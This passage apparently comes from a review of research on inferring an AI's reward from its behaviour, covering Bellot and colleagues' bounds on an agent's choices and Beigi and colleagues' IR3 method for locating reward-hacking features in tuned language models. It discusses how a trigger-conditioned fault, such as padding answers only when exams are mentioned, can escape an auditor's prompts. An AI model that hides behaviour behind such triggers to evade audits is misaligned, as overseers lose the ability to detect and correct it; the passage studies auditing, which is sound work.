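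The data still limit the possibilities. The AI's expected advantage for B must be at least

$$P_B(\text{level 1, cured})+P_A(\text{level 1, not cured})-1=0.4+0.2-1=-0.4,$$

and by a similar calculation it can be at most 0.8. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 from the start, with B curing 80% of all patients there and A failing to cure 50%, the lower limit would be 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Observing the AI in further environments can also tighten the limits. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out.

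B's advantage has a wider range of possible values when the AI's reward is unknown. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that this measure is good at least 90% of the time when the patient has recovered. The lower bound on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows of no link between the AI's measure and recovery, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

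These theorems assume that the agent maximises expected reward under some causal model of the world. They allow any model that fits the data, even a contrived one. Assumptions about which variables affect which can narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues illustrate their results with calculations like these but don't test them on language models.

Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can lead to the same policy. They argue that IR3 doesn't have to recover the original reward, only one that faithfully explains the observed change and supports stable changes to individual features. It is reasonable not to require the original reward when repairing a model on familiar prompts, because the constant for each prompt doesn't affect training and the researchers can measure whether the fault has gone.

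A residual reward that explains the observed change may still fail on unfamiliar prompts. For example, tuning might teach a model to pad its answers only when a prompt mentions an exam. If none of the auditor's prompts do, a residual of zero for padding would explain the observed change perfectly, but it would not predict the padding on prompts that mention exams.

The second half, about features, is weaker even on familiar prompts. Beigi and colleagues prove that the differences in reward between responses to a prompt are unique, but they take the hacking features from inside one network. Suppose the reward is detail plus length. One network might compute these as two features, so that removing length leaves detail. Another might compute their sum as a single feature, so that removing it removes both. Both networks give every response the same reward, so samples from the language models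 can't show which split is right. Beigi and colleagues repeated the reward reconstruction with three random seeds but don't report whether the same hacking features appeared each time.
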